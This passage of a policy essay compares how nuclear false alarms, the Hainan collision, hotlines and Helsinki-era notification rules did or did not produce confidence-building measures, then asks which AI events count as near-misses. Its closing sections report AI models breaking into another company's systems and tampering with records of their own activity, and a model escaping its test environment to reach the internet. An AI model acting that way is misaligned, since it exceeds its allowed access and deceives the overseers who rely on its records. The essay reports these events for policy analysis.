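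On 14 November the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote secretly to President Jimmy Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that nobody had told America's top leaders about the warning at the time. His private warning about an accident that could kill both men might have led to an agreement. But the United States replied that the Soviet message was "inaccurate and unacceptable" and that American forces were under reliable control. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, found the wording gratuitously insulting. Moscow answered that the reply was not satisfactory, and about six weeks after Brezhnev's letter Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan.

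The two governments also had a gap to fix, because the 1971 accidents agreement did not clearly require them to notify each other when a computer displayed missiles but its sensors had detected nothing. Brezhnev seems to have learned of the alarm from the American press.

Three more false alarms followed, on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980. The Pentagon blamed the June alarms on a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD's computer routinely sent messages showing "000" incoming missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, so first 2 and then 200 missiles seemed to be coming, and bomber crews started their engines.

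Accounts differ on when Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, took a night-time call reporting 2,200 missiles. The National Security Archive places it in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The number fits June better, because the chip was producing twos then.

The American response was domestic. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter that another false alert might happen but that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater wrote a report, which *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) uses to reconstruct the events. *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War* (Odom, 1980), a White House memo, records one adviser's view that a study of accidental war might help politically by making the White House appear to be in charge. The engineers had some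 success, and NORAD launched no fighters in June. But a government has little reason to negotiate with a rival about a computer fault it can repair itself.

In March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It landed near the town of Mian Channu and killed nobody. India took two days to admit the accident, so Pakistani officers had to judge for themselves whether they were under attack. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, but India held its own and dismissed three air force officers. Since 2005 the two countries had notified each other of ballistic missile tests, but that rule did not cover cruise missiles or accidental launches. They could have closed this gap with a short agreement to report accidental launches at once, but none followed.

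### The joint warning centre that stalled

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. They had notified more than thirty countries, including Russia, but the notice never reached the Russian radar operators, who briefly mistook the rocket for a missile. President Boris Yeltsin then announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

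A former CIA official called this the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Podvig rates the danger three out of ten and doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day. He finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. Russia Matters also quotes Russian journalists who thought the Kremlin wanted to remind the West of its nuclear power while the war in Chechnya was making its army look weak. Governments can exaggerate near-misses as well as hide them, so leaders' statements are an unreliable guide to how dangerous an event was.

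In September 1998 Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton agreed to create a joint centre for sharing early-warning data, and the two countries signed a full agreement in June 2000. The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) cites the need to minimise the consequences of a false missile warning. About three dozen American and Russian officers were to work together in Moscow and compare each country's sensor data on a launch, including its time, place and direction. If another research rocket alarmed Russian radar operators, the American officers at the centre could tell the Russians what it was.

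The rocket may not have been the main reason for the project. *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification* (Collina, 2010) attributes the project to American fears that Russia's early-warning system was in poor condition and might cause a mistaken launch. A 2001 news report republished by Fox News (2015) mentions both the rocket and the decay of Russia's warning satellites.

The centre then stalled as lawyers argued over whether Americans working on it would pay Russian taxes and who would be liable for damage. The U.S. State Department's *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), a leaked cable, records the American side's examples, including a drunken visitor destroying computer equipment and an accident in the car park. The Russian lawyers were willing to agree that the two governments would not sue each other, but they wanted American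 contractors to carry insurance and be subject to Russian law.

By then politics had made the project harder too. In April 2007 two Russian officials said its fate depended on an American plan to station ten missile interceptors in Poland, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle*. Collina reported in July 2010 that the centre still did not exist. Under the White House text, the agreement was to last ten years, until June 2010, unless the two governments extended it.

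The two militaries had already shown that they could do this work. From 21 December 1999 to 16 January 2000, 18 Russian officers sat with American counterparts at a temporary centre in Colorado, in case the date change to 2000 disrupted their computers. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance* describes this as a brief practical demonstration. It had a fixed deadline, and because it took place on an American air base, nobody had to build anything in Moscow.

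The permanent centre probably failed because neither government cared enough about it to hurry. Five years after a scare that lasted minutes, the leaders were willing to sign an agreement, but their officials did not treat it as urgent. The centre was more complicated than the 1963 hotline, which opened ten weeks after the signing. It needed a building and foreign staff in Moscow, whereas each government had installed its own end of the hotline in its own capital. But the legal problems could be solved, since Washington and Moscow settled the same questions in 2006 for a more contentious project on disposing of plutonium.

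### The collision off Hainan

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter crashed and its pilot, Wang Wei, died. The American plane fell at least 5,000 feet before its crew regained control and made an emergency landing on Hainan. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

The United States and China had already tried to prevent this kind of accident. In January 1998 they signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which borrowed from the US-Soviet naval agreement of 1972 and provided for annual talks. But it left out the signalling system the American and Soviet navies had developed. Stars and Stripes' *U.S. and China discuss hot line* reports that the promised details, such as how crews would exchange call signs and radio frequencies, never materialised. In December 2000 Washington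 formally protested about dangerous flying by Chinese pilots.

The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) describes the crisis day by day. At first, American officials could not reach anyone senior in Beijing. China announced the collision about 13 hours after it happened and said that the American plane had suddenly veered into the Chinese fighter. Admiral Dennis Blair, the American commander in the Pacific, replied that the American plane was the size of an airliner and had been flying in a straight line, at about half the fighter's speed. Jiang Zemin, the Chinese president, demanded an apology and an end to American reconnaissance flights along the coast.

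The crew went home after the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, delivered a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" about the pilot's death and the landing without verbal clearance. Prueher (2001) also agreed to a meeting on how to avoid such collisions. The two sides met on 18 and 19 April, but China put its foreign ministry in charge, ruled out talks between the two militaries and chose not to base the meeting on the 1998 agreement. China later asked for about $1 million in costs and rejected the Pentagon's offer of $34,567.

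A collision, a sympathetic letter and an existing forum for discussing safety still produced no new rules. The main reason is probably that the two governments disagreed about what had gone wrong. Washington blamed reckless flying, which rules could reduce. Beijing objected to the flights themselves, and rules for intercepting American planes safely might have made the flights easier to continue.

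The Soviet navy had accepted such rules once it had valuable ships around the world to protect. China met American forces mostly near its own coast, so it had less to gain. Mark Valencia, in Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?*, adds that many of these encounters are deliberate and that rules for unplanned encounters will not prevent them.

The American and Chinese defence ministries signed rules of behaviour for encounters at sea in November 2014, and rules for aircraft ten months later. These could count as a late result of the collision, but the first came thirteen years after it, and dangerous encounters continued. The U.S. Naval Institute article on these agreements suggests that publicity is part of the problem. At the private US-Soviet reviews, a Soviet admiral could admit that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promise to punish him. A Chinese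 admiral is unlikely to do that after video of the incident has appeared on social media. The article also points out that the American and Soviet signatories acted on behalf of their governments, while the agreements with China are only between defence ministries. This, it argues, makes it easier for the leadership in Beijing to tell its ministry to break off contact.

### Phone links and unanswered calls

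China was reluctant to talk before the Hainan incident and has remained so since. According to Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and again in 2001.

The United States therefore pressed for a dedicated military line. Patterson reports in *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries* that the Pentagon announced an agreement on a Defense Telephone Link on 29 February 2008, after years of talks. To use the line, one side requests an encrypted call between senior officials, and the other has 48 hours or more to reply, although nothing prevents the officials from talking immediately.

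Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) reports that the US military tried the hotline in March 2009, when Chinese ships surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. "No one answered. It just rang," recalled Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the US Navy. The two militaries did not talk until about 24 hours later. David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the Pentagon, said that Chinese officers answered test calls and holiday greetings. When the Americans raised anything sensitive, he said, the officers promised to check with their leaders, and then nothing happened.

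In February 2023, after American fighters shot down what Beijing called a civilian weather balloon, the Chinese military declined an American call about it. China's defense ministry said the United States had not created "the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist, said the two countries disagreed about what hotlines are for and that the equipment was not at fault. Chinese leaders decide slowly and collectively, which makes it hard for a general to speak freely on the phone. They also suspect that Washington uses hotlines to escape the consequences of its provocations.

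Beijing can also cut off contact to put pressure on Washington. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* notes that the Chinese military has suspended exchanges to press demands such as an end to American arms sales to Taiwan. This works because the United States visibly wants the channel more than China does. Karson and Koh argue that the best protection is for both governments to see roughly equal risk, because then neither has anything to gain by withholding the channel.

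There is less agreement on how a channel should operate. Chen (2023), in *A Crisis in Communication*, thinks hotlines need a foundation of trust and that governments should reserve them for true emergencies. Karson and Koh want regular non-emergency exchanges to keep a channel working. Sedney's experience suggests that routine use alone will not solve the problem, since the Chinese side answered routine calls all along. But the Soviet leadership hardly trusted Washington in 1967 and still used the hotline, which weakens the case for waiting for trust.

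Military contacts have improved since then. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the two militaries held their annual talks under the 1998 agreement in November 2026, two weeks after a working group on crisis communication met in Washington. These meetings show that the channels work when the leaders want good relations. The earlier failures came when relations were bad, so it is harder to know whether anyone would answer after another fatal collision.

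### How people interpret a near-miss

People may draw the wrong lesson from a near-miss even when everyone knows about it. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that organisations learn from obvious failures but treat near-misses as successes. In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near-miss or a failure. They rated the near-miss manager about the same as the successful one, even though he had avoided failure only by luck.

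In later experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave participants data on how often something failed, and told only some of them about earlier near-misses. Those who were told about the near-misses were more willing to choose the riskier option. They felt less at risk, even though they had not necessarily concluded that failure was less likely.

The effect of a near-miss depends on how people interpret it. In 2012 Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin tested this with decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes their finding that people underestimate later danger when they see a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur. People who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more likely to take precautions. For example, a woman whose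 house survives a storm might decide that it is strong and stay at home during the next one, while a neighbour who noticed that a falling tree missed his bedroom by a metre might leave.

In his report to Carter, Brown warned that another false alert was possible, but he took comfort from the fact that people had caught the errors. That was weak evidence of safety. If each of the four American alarms had a one-in-twenty chance of ending in disaster, the chance of surviving all four would still be 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Shulman saw the problem at the time and wrote that the "complacency" about handling false alerts disturbed him.

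These experiments tested individuals making mostly hypothetical choices, so they are only suggestive about governments, which have specialists to challenge a leader's first impression. The researchers also left open what happens when people in the same group have interpreted near-misses differently, a problem that two rival governments may have. In November 1979 Brezhnev thought the American system had nearly failed, while officials in Washington thought it had held. An actual disaster leaves less room for such disagreement, which may partly explain why governments acted faster after Chernobyl than after any false alarm.

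### Conditions for a crisis to lead to a measure

Four conditions separate these failures from the hotline and the Chernobyl conventions.

- **Both leaderships know about the event.** Officers or technicians cannot negotiate an agreement, and a rival cannot respond to an alarm it has never heard of.
- **Both see it as a shared danger.** Each government believes that the same thing could hurt it next time, even if it blames the other for this one.
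- **They can name a fault that a joint measure would fix.** In 1962 it was slow messages and in 1986 it was late warning. "The other side's aggression" does not count.
- **Relations survive the event.** The two governments are still willing to negotiate afterwards, and remain so until the measure is working.

| Event | Known to both leaderships | Seen as a shared danger | Fault a joint measure could fix | Relations survived | Result |
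|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Yes | Yes | Slow messages | Yes | Hotline agreed in 8 months |
| American false alarm, November 1979 | Yes | In Moscow, but hardly in Washington | No duty to explain computer errors | No | Domestic repairs |
| Petrov's false alarm, 1983 | No | No | Not discussed | Already poor | None |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Late warning | Yes | Two conventions in 5 months |
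| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Yes | To some extent | Warnings that did not reach operators | At first | Centre agreed but not open by 2010 |
| Hainan collision, 2001 | Yes | No | Disputed | Yes, but strained | No new rules until 2014 |
| Indian missile, 2022 | Yes | Mainly in Pakistan | No duty to report accidental launches | Already poor | Domestic inquiry |
| Chinese balloon, 2023 | Yes | No | Disputed | Contacts broken off for months | No new measure |

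The two events that met all four conditions led to agreements within months, while none of the others led to a working measure in less than a decade. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the conditions were drawn from the same few cases they are supposed to explain. The best evidence of whether two governments saw a shared danger is what their leaders said beforehand, such as Khrushchev's letter about the knot or the American reply to Brezhnev.

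The second condition, seeing the problem as shared, was probably the hardest to meet. The United States and the Soviet Union both knew about the false alarm of November 1979 and could have found a fault to fix, but the United States did not think it shared a problem with the Soviet Union.

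## Measures that states agreed without a crisis

Rival states do not always need a crisis before they can agree on a confidence-building measure. The naval agreement of 1972 is weaker evidence of this because it followed years of collisions. Stronger evidence comes from measures against dangers that had not recently caused a disaster or a scare. Governments agreed in 1975 to announce military exercises in Europe, in 1988 to announce missile launches and in 2013 to discuss cyber incidents. They seem to have agreed because the measure was part of a wider bargain, because they were already negotiating or because it required little of them, whereas a crisis prompted the hotline agreement of 1963.

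### The Helsinki bargain

The two sides at Helsinki wanted different things. The Soviet Union had been proposing a European security agreement since 1954, mainly to confirm the continent's postwar order. According to the US State Department's *Document of The Stockholm Conference* (1986), NATO members would negotiate only if the United States and Canada participated fully and the agenda included human rights. Moscow would have preferred to leave out specific military measures, and the first concrete Eastern proposal, in 1969, contained none.

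The Soviet Union accepted advance notice of military exercises in the Final Act because it wanted the rest of the document. The US State Department's *Background Paper on Soviet CBM Policy* (1977), a secret assessment shared with US allies, describes the measures as "part of the price" of the agreement. The Soviet delegation tried to concede as little as possible. It responded to a proposal for 60 days' notice of major manoeuvres by suggesting five, and the negotiators settled on 21. Notice remained voluntary, and on Soviet territory it covered only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of the European borders.

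Accounts differ on who insisted on the measures. The State Department paper calls them essentially an American invention. Darilek credits the neutral and nonaligned states, which resented their exclusion from separate talks on troop cuts, and writes that neither superpower genuinely welcomed the measures. An American briefing paper in the Ford Library also says the smaller European countries urged them. NATO's *Draft Study on Confidence Building Measures* (1979) gives some of the credit to the Allies, who decided in 1972 that the conference needed concrete military content as well as declarations. These accounts are compatible if the United States supplied much of the idea, which dates from the 1950s, and much of the pressure to adopt it came from the smaller states. Those states had good reason to press for the measures, since they were next to the military exercises and had no seat in the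 troop talks.

The Soviet military disliked the result. Its advisers suspected that the West wanted advance notice so it could put spying equipment in place, and they sometimes overruled Soviet diplomats. In the last days of the conference, the Soviet leadership was anxious to finish and apparently excluded the military advisers. A leader can therefore override his generals without being frightened first, if he badly wants an agreement for other reasons.

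Soviet generals kept control of how their country carried out the measures. On Sunday 4 January 1976, the defence ministry called in foreign attachés to announce an exercise exactly 21 days before it began. The ministry invited observers from five nearby countries, treated them courteously and showed them little of military interest. Still, by February 1979 NATO had counted 22 major manoeuvres, 13 by its own members and nine by the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, and governments had given notice of all of them.

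The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* later described compliance over the whole decade as "spotty to non-existent". That is too harsh on the early notices of large manoeuvres, but fairer to the looser promises, such as notice of smaller exercises. Hungary announced one smaller exercise a day ahead and another on the day it began.

### Stronger rules at Stockholm

The Final Act also called for regular follow-up meetings, so governments had to discuss the measures again whether or not anything had gone wrong. The second meeting began in November 1980 and ended in September 1983, the month a Soviet fighter shot down the Korean airliner. The meeting still produced a mandate for a conference in Stockholm on verifiable measures that would apply as far east as the Urals.

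The Stockholm conference opened in January 1984, and within a week NATO had proposed six measures, including inspections. The two sides then argued for eighteen months over whether to adopt concrete measures, because the Soviet Union preferred general declarations. They reached agreement in September 1986, three days late, after stopping the conference clock on the 19th to stay formally within their mandate's deadline.

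The new Stockholm rules required governments to give 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. The Helsinki rules had let a division of 14,000 soldiers train near a border without notice. Governments also had to announce exercises of more than 40,000 troops a year ahead, and those of more than 75,000 two years ahead. A suspicious neighbour could demand an inspection, and the host had no right to refuse unless it had already accepted three that year. For an inspection from the air, the host had to provide an aircraft within 12 hours.

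Darilek describes these rules as growing out of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and the threats to Poland that followed. Those events explain why Western governments wanted binding rules with inspections, but not why Moscow agreed, and its resistance to inspection was the main obstacle. Hotta (2021) attributes that decision to Mikhail Gorbachev working with his foreign minister, who had no diplomatic experience, and the Soviet diplomat at the talks. The Chernobyl explosion may have helped, since Moscow's secrecy about the reactor had embarrassed it just a few months before it signalled that it would accept inspection. But the US State Department credits an earlier event, the Geneva summit of November 1985, with giving the talks political impetus.

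Lundin recalls that the military establishments of several countries, not only Soviet officers, strongly resisted inspection. He thinks three visits a year were too few to do much against a surprise attack, and that the real breakthrough was states' acceptance of inspection in principle.

### Notice of missile launches

The 1988 launch agreement is the clearest case of a measure that no event prompted. Both superpowers regularly fired long-range missiles for testing and training, and neither wanted the other to mistake a test for an attack. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Ronald Reagan proposed notice of all such launches in 1982, before the most dangerous months of 1983. Both sides then wrote similar procedures into the draft of START, the treaty they were negotiating to reduce strategic weapons.

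By spring 1988 the treaty was still unfinished and Reagan was about to visit Moscow. In mid-May the Americans proposed taking the passage on launches out of the draft and signing it separately. According to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988), the Soviet side agreed on the Sunday before the signing and produced a text very close to the American one. The measure had taken six years to reach the mid-May proposal, and the foreign ministers signed it about two weeks later, on 31 May.

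The Americans had separated the hotline from a disarmament treaty in the same way, but that was just after the missile crisis. In 1988 they did so without a crisis, prompted only by an upcoming summit.

The agreement put little burden on either military. *Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement* (1988) requires at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area, sent through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. For a submarine launch, a government need only name the body of water or the quarter of the ocean, so it doesn't give away the submarine's position. A notice remains valid for four days, which allows for delays.

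### The Hague Code and a North Korean rocket

In November 2002, 93 countries subscribed to the Hague Code of Conduct, under which they announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets and declare their missile policies each year. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *The HCoC* (2026) says the American-Soviet launch agreements inspired the code. Its history only partly fits the pattern of measures adopted in calm.

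*Origins and Development of the Hague Code of Conduct* (Van Diepen, 2022) traces the idea of a worldwide missile agreement to 1987. The idea made little progress until August 1998, when North Korea launched a rocket over Japan. Van Diepen, a former American official responsible for missile policy, calls the launch "a shocking demonstration" of what export controls could not stop. Congress responded in May 1999 by requiring a national missile defence. In June, Boris Yeltsin proposed a global missile control system as an alternative to such defences. At about the same time, the United States stopped opposing European ideas for new missile rules, although it had considered those ideas unrealistic.

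The launch therefore seems to have helped change an important government's position, although the code took another four years. Two choices about procedure also did much to bring the code about. The drafting began inside the Missile Technology Control Regime, a fairly like-minded group of countries that coordinate their controls on missile exports, before other governments joined. The drafters also made the code politically binding instead of a treaty, so it needed no talks on verification or votes on ratification.

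In return, the states accepted weak terms. Governments declare their missile "policies" rather than their programmes, partly so that countries without missiles have something to declare. Kimball reports that notices cover the general class of missile and the planned direction of flight. The 1988 agreement, by contrast, requires coordinates for the impact area. Héau and Maitre write in *The golden decade of non-proliferation* that rising tensions have since kept states from going further.

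### Links for cyber incidents

In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced several measures to prevent a misunderstood cyber incident from causing a crisis. The two countries' computer emergency teams would regularly exchange technical data on malicious software. Officials could inquire urgently through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and the White House cyber coordinator would have a direct voice line to a senior official in Moscow. For example, if an attack on an American power station seemed to come from Russian computers, American officials could ask whether the Russian government knew about it before deciding how to respond.

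The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* attributes the measures to two years of talks and the rapid growth of the technology, not to a particular attack. The Moscow Times' *US, Russia Work to Expand Cooperation in Cyberspace* reported the plans in December 2011, when relations were already strained. The new links were also cheap, because the centres already had staff on duty day and night and the voice line became part of the existing hotline system.

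The American government first used what officials called the cyber hotline in 2016, to complain about Russian interference in the presidential election. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that each side sent four messages and that only three of the eight were substantive. Moscow denied involvement and said it had suffered some of the same activity. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, told the committee that using the line answered a frequent Russian objection that Washington was not going through official channels. She considered Obama's earlier warning to Putin, given in person, the main one. The line could do little about an operation that Washington believed was deliberate, since Moscow would probably have denied responsibility whether or not it was guilty.

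### Limits agreed in advance

Governments have also restricted some military activities before those activities became common. The following two cases are arms control measures, not CBMs, so they don't belong in the four boxes, but they are relevant to the broader idea that states act only after seeing the harm.

In 1959 twelve countries, including both superpowers, signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent. Their armies had little there to give up, and their scientists had just worked there together during the International Geophysical Year. The treaty also set aside the rival territorial claims that might have caused conflict.

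In 1995 governments banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch had campaigned for a ban, drawing the attention that a disaster might otherwise have drawn. A scheduled review of an existing weapons convention gave governments a place to negotiate it. Because the ban still allowed armies to use lasers for finding ranges and guiding weapons, governments gave up little by agreeing to it.

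### Background fear and triggering events

A sceptic could object that none of these measures was free of crisis, because they all came after decades of Cold War fear. The OSCE, which grew out of the Helsinki talks, says the 1975 measures responded to concerns that a state could use large exercises to launch a surprise attack. Soviet-led forces had held exercises in and around Czechoslovakia before invading it in August 1968.

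Background fear is a lasting worry about a danger, and it is present whether or not governments are reaching agreements. A triggering event happens on a particular date and leads at least one government to drop an objection or make an offer. The superpowers feared nuclear war in July 1962, when Moscow tied better communications to general disarmament, and they still feared it in April 1963, when Moscow dropped that condition. That fear cannot by itself explain the change, but the missile crisis, which happened between the two dates, can.

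By this test, Helsinki had no clear trigger. The invasion of Czechoslovakia came seven years before the Final Act, and the Eastern proposal of 1969 still left out military measures. No obvious event explains the signing of the launch agreement in 1988 either. Stockholm is less clear, because events in Afghanistan and Poland led Western governments to ask for more but did not make Moscow agree. The Hague Code does not count as a crisis-free measure, because the North Korean launch probably changed American policy. Even without Stockholm and the Hague Code, enough cases remain to reject the claim that rivals never agree without a crisis.

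States may still need some background fear to agree on such measures, even without a crisis, since none of these cases involves rivals who felt safe. The November 2024 US-China statement on human control of nuclear weapons followed no AI disaster, but it dealt with a danger that both governments had long feared.

Some later measures also built on earlier ones that a crisis had helped bring about. The launch agreement relies on the risk reduction centres, and the cyber measures rely on both the centres and the hotline. Two rivals might therefore need a crisis to agree on a first measure but not on later ones. Helsinki is the best evidence against this, because its rules did not depend on an existing link and bound 35 states, most of which had never had a hotline with anyone.

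### How the measures compare

Measures agreed without a crisis generally took longer. The Helsinki talks and the Stockholm conference each lasted almost three years, and the agreement to give notice of missile launches took six years from proposal to signature. The hotline and the Chernobyl conventions took only months. This supports the weaker claim that a crisis speeds up agreement, but those two are the fastest cases that followed a crisis, and several other agreements that followed scares took four years or more.

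| Measure | When a government should act | Use | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 (crisis) | In a "time of emergency", which the text does not define | Twenty messages in June 1967 | Still working in 2013 |
| Chernobyl notification convention, 1986 (crisis) | When a release could affect safety abroad, as judged by the state that had the accident | Needed only after an accident | Still in force, with 136 parties |
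| Helsinki notices, 1975 (no clear trigger) | 21 days before an exercise of more than 25,000 troops | All 22 major NATO and Warsaw Pact manoeuvres by early 1979 | Stronger rules followed in 1986 |
| Launch notification, 1988 (no trigger) | 24 hours before any launch of a long-range land-based or submarine missile | Routine | Both sides said in 2023 that they would continue |
| Cyber inquiries, 2013 (no clear trigger) | After an incident "of national concern" | Eight messages in 2016 | Little sign of use since |

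The measures adopted without a crisis look more specific, probably because of what they cover rather than how they originated. Governments plan exercises and missile tests, so rules about them can include exact numbers. Governments cannot describe the next emergency in advance, so the conditions for using the hotline and the cyber link are both vague, even though only the hotline followed a crisis. The India-Pakistan rule on exercises also supports this explanation, because it sets an exact threshold despite following two scares.

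What a measure covers also explains most of the difference in how often states use it. Routine notices give officials something to send in ordinary years. The Warsaw Pact sent eleven notices, including two from Hungary, in the first three and a half years after Helsinki. After Stockholm, Western experts expected it to send about 80 a year. An emergency link may go unused for years before it carries its first serious message, and by then the officials who negotiated it may have left.

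A measure is not guaranteed to last, whether or not a crisis prompted it. The 1988 launch agreement has no end date and has lasted longer than some related cooperation. When Washington stopped sending Moscow data in 2023 under New START, a later treaty limiting strategic weapons, a Russian deputy foreign minister said that Russia would keep following the 1988 procedures, China Daily reported. But the cyber measures included a working group under a joint presidential commission, which Washington suspended in 2014 after Russia seized Crimea.

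## Which AI events could count as a near-miss

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another American company, Hugging Face. California officials decided that the break-in fell below the threshold of the state's reporting law, while the OECD's monitoring service labelled it an AI incident. Whether it was the kind of near-miss that has led rival governments to reach agreements depends instead on how much worse it could have been and whether governments could tell what had happened.

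### Three definitions of an AI incident

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has the broadest definition. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, which includes near-misses. For example, an AI system nearly shutting down a power grid would be a hazard, but it would be an incident if the grid did shut down. The most severe category is an AI disaster, which may exceed a society's capacity to cope.

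The hazard category in the OECD's monitor is too broad to pick out the events that matter to rival governments. In *US-China Consider Formal AI Talks to Prevent Military and Economic Crises* (2026), the monitor classed news of possible talks as a hazard because the talks concerned risks that could plausibly cause harm. The monitor uses AI to label news reports, and its labels are not the OECD's official view.

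California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), is much narrower. An analysis by the California Assembly lists what counts as a "critical safety incident":

- Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
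- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

According to Brookings, a company has 15 days to report such an incident, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that every category except deception requires actual harm, which at the top of the range means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. New York and Illinois use the same definition. A near-miss is therefore reportable in these states only if the model deceived its developer.

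Karson and Koh, of the think tank IAPS, defined an AI incident for use in a channel between Washington and Beijing. Their definition covers any discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. It includes near-misses because the event doesn't have to cause actual harm, but it leaves out slow problems such as a model whose performance gradually gets worse. They would also handle clearly hostile acts by states outside this channel. This exclusion makes sense for a channel about shared risks, but it is hard to apply in the first hours of an attack, when nobody knows whether a state is responsible.

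| Definition | Covers an event that did no harm? | Covers the July break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, AI incident | No | Yes, at least as harm to property |
| OECD, AI hazard | Yes | Yes, since it could have done more harm |
| California's SB 53 | Only if the model deceived its developer and showed a higher catastrophic risk | No, according to the state |
| Karson and Koh | Yes, if it calls for an urgent, large-scale response | Doubtful, because the two companies contained it largely themselves |

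Later evidence weakens the state's answer. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it unclear whether the models had deceived OpenAI, because public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide anything. On 10 August an official from the governor's emergency office told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Sixteen days later two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published evidence that some of the models had tampered with records of their own activity. The state could still argue that the event did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk. But Arnold and Llerena are right in their broader criticism that officials often cannot tell whether an event meets such a definition until they have the information a report would give them.

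The two governments also lack a common definition of an AI incident. By July 2025, only China and the European Union had made incident reports mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Congress had not defined an AI incident as of September 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* therefore puts shared definitions first among the tasks of a standing dialogue. China might not be willing to adopt American definitions. In a 30 August commentary translated by ChinaTalk, a commentary channel of Chinese state television complained that American companies were presenting commercial competition as a safety issue, and asked for a scientific definition that both sides could accept.

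### Tracing an event to an AI system

In earlier cases, a frightening event led quickly to a confidence-building measure when both leaderships knew about it, saw a shared danger, and could name a fault that a joint measure would fix, and when relations between them survived. With AI, somebody must also be able to trace the event to an AI system. Tracing the cause was hardly an issue when ships collided or a reactor exploded.

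When an AI system may have been involved in an incident, investigators have to find out whether a machine or a person carried out the act, whose machine it was, and whether anyone ordered the act. Each question is harder to answer than the one before. The victim of a cyberattack may be able to tell from its own records that a machine carried it out. To learn whose machine it was, the victim may need help from the owner, who may not know either. A rival government cares most about whether anyone gave the order, and the owner holds the best evidence on that.

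If the investigation stalls early, the event will probably not lead to an AI confidence-building measure. A government that sees only an intrusion will treat it as a crime or espionage. If it wrongly concludes that a rival ordered the attack, it will treat the attack as a hostile act, and the case will resemble the Hainan collision more than Chernobyl.

### The alarm over Mythos

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic held back its model Mythos Preview because of how quickly it could find and exploit serious security flaws. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic briefed congressional staff on what such models meant for cybersecurity. ChinaTalk says Anthropic held Mythos back partly because it had escaped its test environment, reached the internet and emailed one of the company's researchers. Most of the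 alarm, however, was about the model's capabilities rather than its escape.

Karson and Koh think the alarm still changed the Trump administration's approach to frontier AI and led to an executive order. According to Fortune (2026), the 2 June order lets the government review powerful new models for up to 30 days before launch. Fortune also writes that in the same month the administration used export controls to block two later Anthropic models after reports that users could get round one model's safeguards on hacking. Karson and Koh write that Mythos also worried Chinese specialists in AI risk.

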